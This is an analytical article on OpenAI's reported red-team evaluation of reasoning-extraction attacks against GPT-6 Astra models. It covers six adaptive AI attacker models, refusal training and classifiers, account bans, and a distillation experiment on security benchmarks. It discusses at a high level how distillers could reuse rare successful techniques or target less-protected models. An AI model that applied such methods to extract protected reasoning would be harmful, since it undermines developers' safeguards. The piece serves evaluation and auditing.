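Six AI models played the attackers, according to 日本時事新聞. They had only the information an outside user would have, and they adapted their approach to the replies they got. This is a harder test than a fixed list of requests, which a defence can learn to recognise. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) also describes the evaluation as adaptive and automated. Neither article gives the number of attempts or defines a success.

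Both the model and its defences changed between the two columns. OpenAI uses past successful attacks as examples to train its models to refuse requests for protected reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check what users send and what the model produces, including the values it passes to outside tools. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI also tied reasoning to the conversation that produced it, much as Anthropic does with preserved thinking, and stopped older, less protected models from reading newer models' reasoning.

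OpenAI has begun adding some of these improvements to GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. If OpenAI repeated the test on Astra with every improvement that can run on it, the result would show how much of the fall came from the defences and how much from the new model.

### How much weight can 0.2 percent bear?

A rate as low as 0.2 percent is based on only a few successes unless the test was very large. If the attackers made 1,000 attempts (an invented number), only two succeeded, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.7 percent. With 10,000 attempts and 20 successes, the range would narrow to roughly 0.1 to 0.3 percent. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion that extraction became much harder, but it makes the exact figure of 270 times less reliable.

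The average also hides differences between attackers. If each of the six made the same number of attempts, five could have failed every time while the sixth succeeded 1.2 percent of the time, in which case a real distiller would copy the sixth attacker's method.

For the same reason, a distiller would choose whichever kind of reasoning is easier to get. On GPT-6 Astra that was reasoning from an earlier request, with a success rate of 54.0 percent. On GPT-6.2 Astra it is reasoning from the current request, with a success rate of 0.9 percent. The distiller's best available success rate therefore fell by a factor of 60, or 98.3 percent. This is still a very large improvement, and it is a more useful figure than the 99.6 percent in the first row.

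Even a rare success can matter if a distiller can repeat it. If a lab tries 12,000 different techniques and 0.2 percent of them work, it has 24 working techniques and can use each one thousands of times until OpenAI notices. How worrying this is depends on what OpenAI counted as an attempt. A 0.2 percent success rate is a much stronger result if each attempt was a long series of messages in which the attacker kept adapting than if it was a single message.

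OpenAI used past attacks in training, so the six attackers may mostly have rediscovered methods that the model had already learned to refuse. If so, the test would overstate how well the defences would work against new methods. Adaptive attackers reduce this problem, but they are limited by their skill and time. An attacker model that stops after an hour could miss methods that a team of engineers would find over months.

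The test also needs a false-positive rate, because a model that refused everything would score zero. Anthropic gave one for its classifier, but OpenAI's document contains none, according to 日本時事新聞. The newspaper also reports problems for honest developers much like those caused by Anthropic's context check, because GPT-6.2 also loses reasoning when a program shortens or edits a conversation, which can make its answers worse.

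### What OpenAI found on its own platform

OpenAI's enforcement figures count real accounts. The company acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week during 2026, and the pace rose considerably over the summer. The rise could mean that distillers opened more accounts or that OpenAI got better at finding them. The figures also don't measure how much reasoning the accounts obtained before OpenAI acted, which Anthropic tried to estimate.

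OpenAI's account of the campaign it described on 30 September leaves the same gap. On 24 and 25 July, at the height of the activity, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, or about four each. 日本時事新聞 points out that this figure counts attempts, and that OpenAI gave no count of successes. The 54 percent from the later test can't be used to estimate them, because GPT-6 Astra wasn't available in July. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people connected with Moonshot, one of the labs that Anthropic accuses, and it shares signs of such activity with other AI companies. That gives Anthropic and OpenAI some way to check each other's attributions, though each also supports the other's case in Washington. OpenAI wants Congress to make it easier to identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities, and it supports tighter controls on chip exports.

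### OpenAI's student models

OpenAI also tested whether hidden reasoning makes better training material, this time for hacking skills. An Astra-class teacher model did programming and defensive security work. OpenAI then trained two student models from the same starting model, one on the teacher's full reasoning traces and the other on the summaries that users see, followed by a light round of reinforcement learning.

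ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro is another security benchmark. The scores below are percentages from the condition where the students could reason longest, up to about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count.

| Benchmark and stage | Summaries | Full traces | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 | 6.4 |
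| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 | 9.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 | 11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 | 7.8 |

The final gaps of 9.8 and 7.8 points fall on either side of the 8.6-point gap Anthropic found on SWE-bench Verified. The companies used different teachers and tests, so the agreement is fairly good evidence that full traces are more useful for distillation than summaries, although both companies had an interest in finding this.

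The experiment is only partial evidence against the argument by Javaheri and colleagues that reinforcement learning can remove the benefit of a defence. On SEC-bench Pro, the student trained on summaries scored about a ninth as much as the other student before reinforcement learning and four-fifths as much afterwards. On ExploitBench the gap widened, but when OpenAI limited the students to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored higher there, by 18.0 to 13.6 percent.

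OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces limits how much skill a student can acquire, and it plans to try other students and training methods. A lab that wanted a strong model would do far more than a light round of reinforcement learning, and this experiment can't show whether the gap would remain after that additional training.

### Why 99.6 percent does not beat 90 to 99 percent

Anthropic estimated how many reasoning tokens real distillers obtained, while OpenAI measured how often its test attackers succeeded. A company running a test knows about every attempt, so it can count both failures and successes, and it can repeat the same test a month later. But the test doesn't show how many attempts real distillers make, which models they choose or how quickly they lose their accounts. An estimate based on real distillers accounts for all of these, provided that the company detects them.

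The two kinds of result can be far apart. In a hypothetical example, distillers make 1 million attempts on each of two companies' models in the spring and succeed 54 percent of the time, which gives them 540,000 traces from each company.

Company A then releases a model on which only 0.2 percent of attempts succeed, but it leaves an older model unprotected. Distillers make 100,000 attempts on each model and get 200 traces from the new one and 54,000 from the old one. Company B only halves the success rate, to 27 percent, but it bans accounts so quickly that distillers make 20,000 attempts.

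| | Fall in success rate on the newest model | Traces obtained afterwards | Fall in traces obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 99.6 percent | 54,200 | 90 percent |
| Company B | 50 percent | 5,400 | 99 percent |

Company A has a much better test result than Company B, but it loses ten times as many traces. If A published its test result and B published its field estimate, the two announcements would look almost equally good.

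The starting points differ as well. More than half of the attempts to get earlier reasoning from GPT-6 Astra succeeded, so OpenAI had a lot of room to improve. A company that cut the success rate of such attempts from 2 percent to 0.2 percent would report a fall of only 90 percent, even though its model would be as resistant as GPT-6.2 Astra was in that part of the test. OpenAI's final rates of 0.2 and 0.9 percent are therefore more informative than the size of the fall. Anthropic's range doesn't give a final rate to compare with them.

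### What an outside auditor would need

To check Anthropic's figure, an auditor would need the token totals used to calculate the ratio, with the dates, models and platforms each total covers. The auditor would also need the rule for deciding what counts as extracted reasoning, and a list of the accounts Anthropic linked to distillers, with the date and evidence for each link. The auditor could then repeat the calculation and see whether Anthropic had investigated the earlier and later periods equally thoroughly.

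Repeating the calculation wouldn't reveal extraction that Anthropic had missed. To find it, the auditor would have to check a large random sample of traffic that Anthropic had not flagged, from both periods, for leaked reasoning. If one unflagged reply in 100,000 contained a leaked trace, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none.

OpenAI's test would be easier to audit because it is smaller and OpenAI controls all of it. An auditor would want the number of attempts and successes for each of the six attackers, the limits on their time and spending, and the transcripts, including a sample of those that OpenAI scored as failures. The auditor would also need to know which past attacks OpenAI had used in training, so as to try others. None of this would show how much reasoning real distillers obtain from OpenAI, which would require a field count like Anthropic's, with the same difficulties.

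Much of this material would have to stay private, because customers' conversations are confidential and a published record of successful attacks would help distillers. An auditor could examine it inside each company and publish only the results. OpenAI advises other developers to record every successful attack and retry them all whenever they change their defences. A company that followed this advice would already have much of what an auditor needs for a test.

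To rank the two companies, the auditor would have to run the same attackers against both, with the same budget and the same definition of success. The attackers would need to be new to both companies, since a set built from OpenAI's records would favour the model trained on them. The auditor would also have to send ordinary requests to both systems and report how many each wrongly refused.
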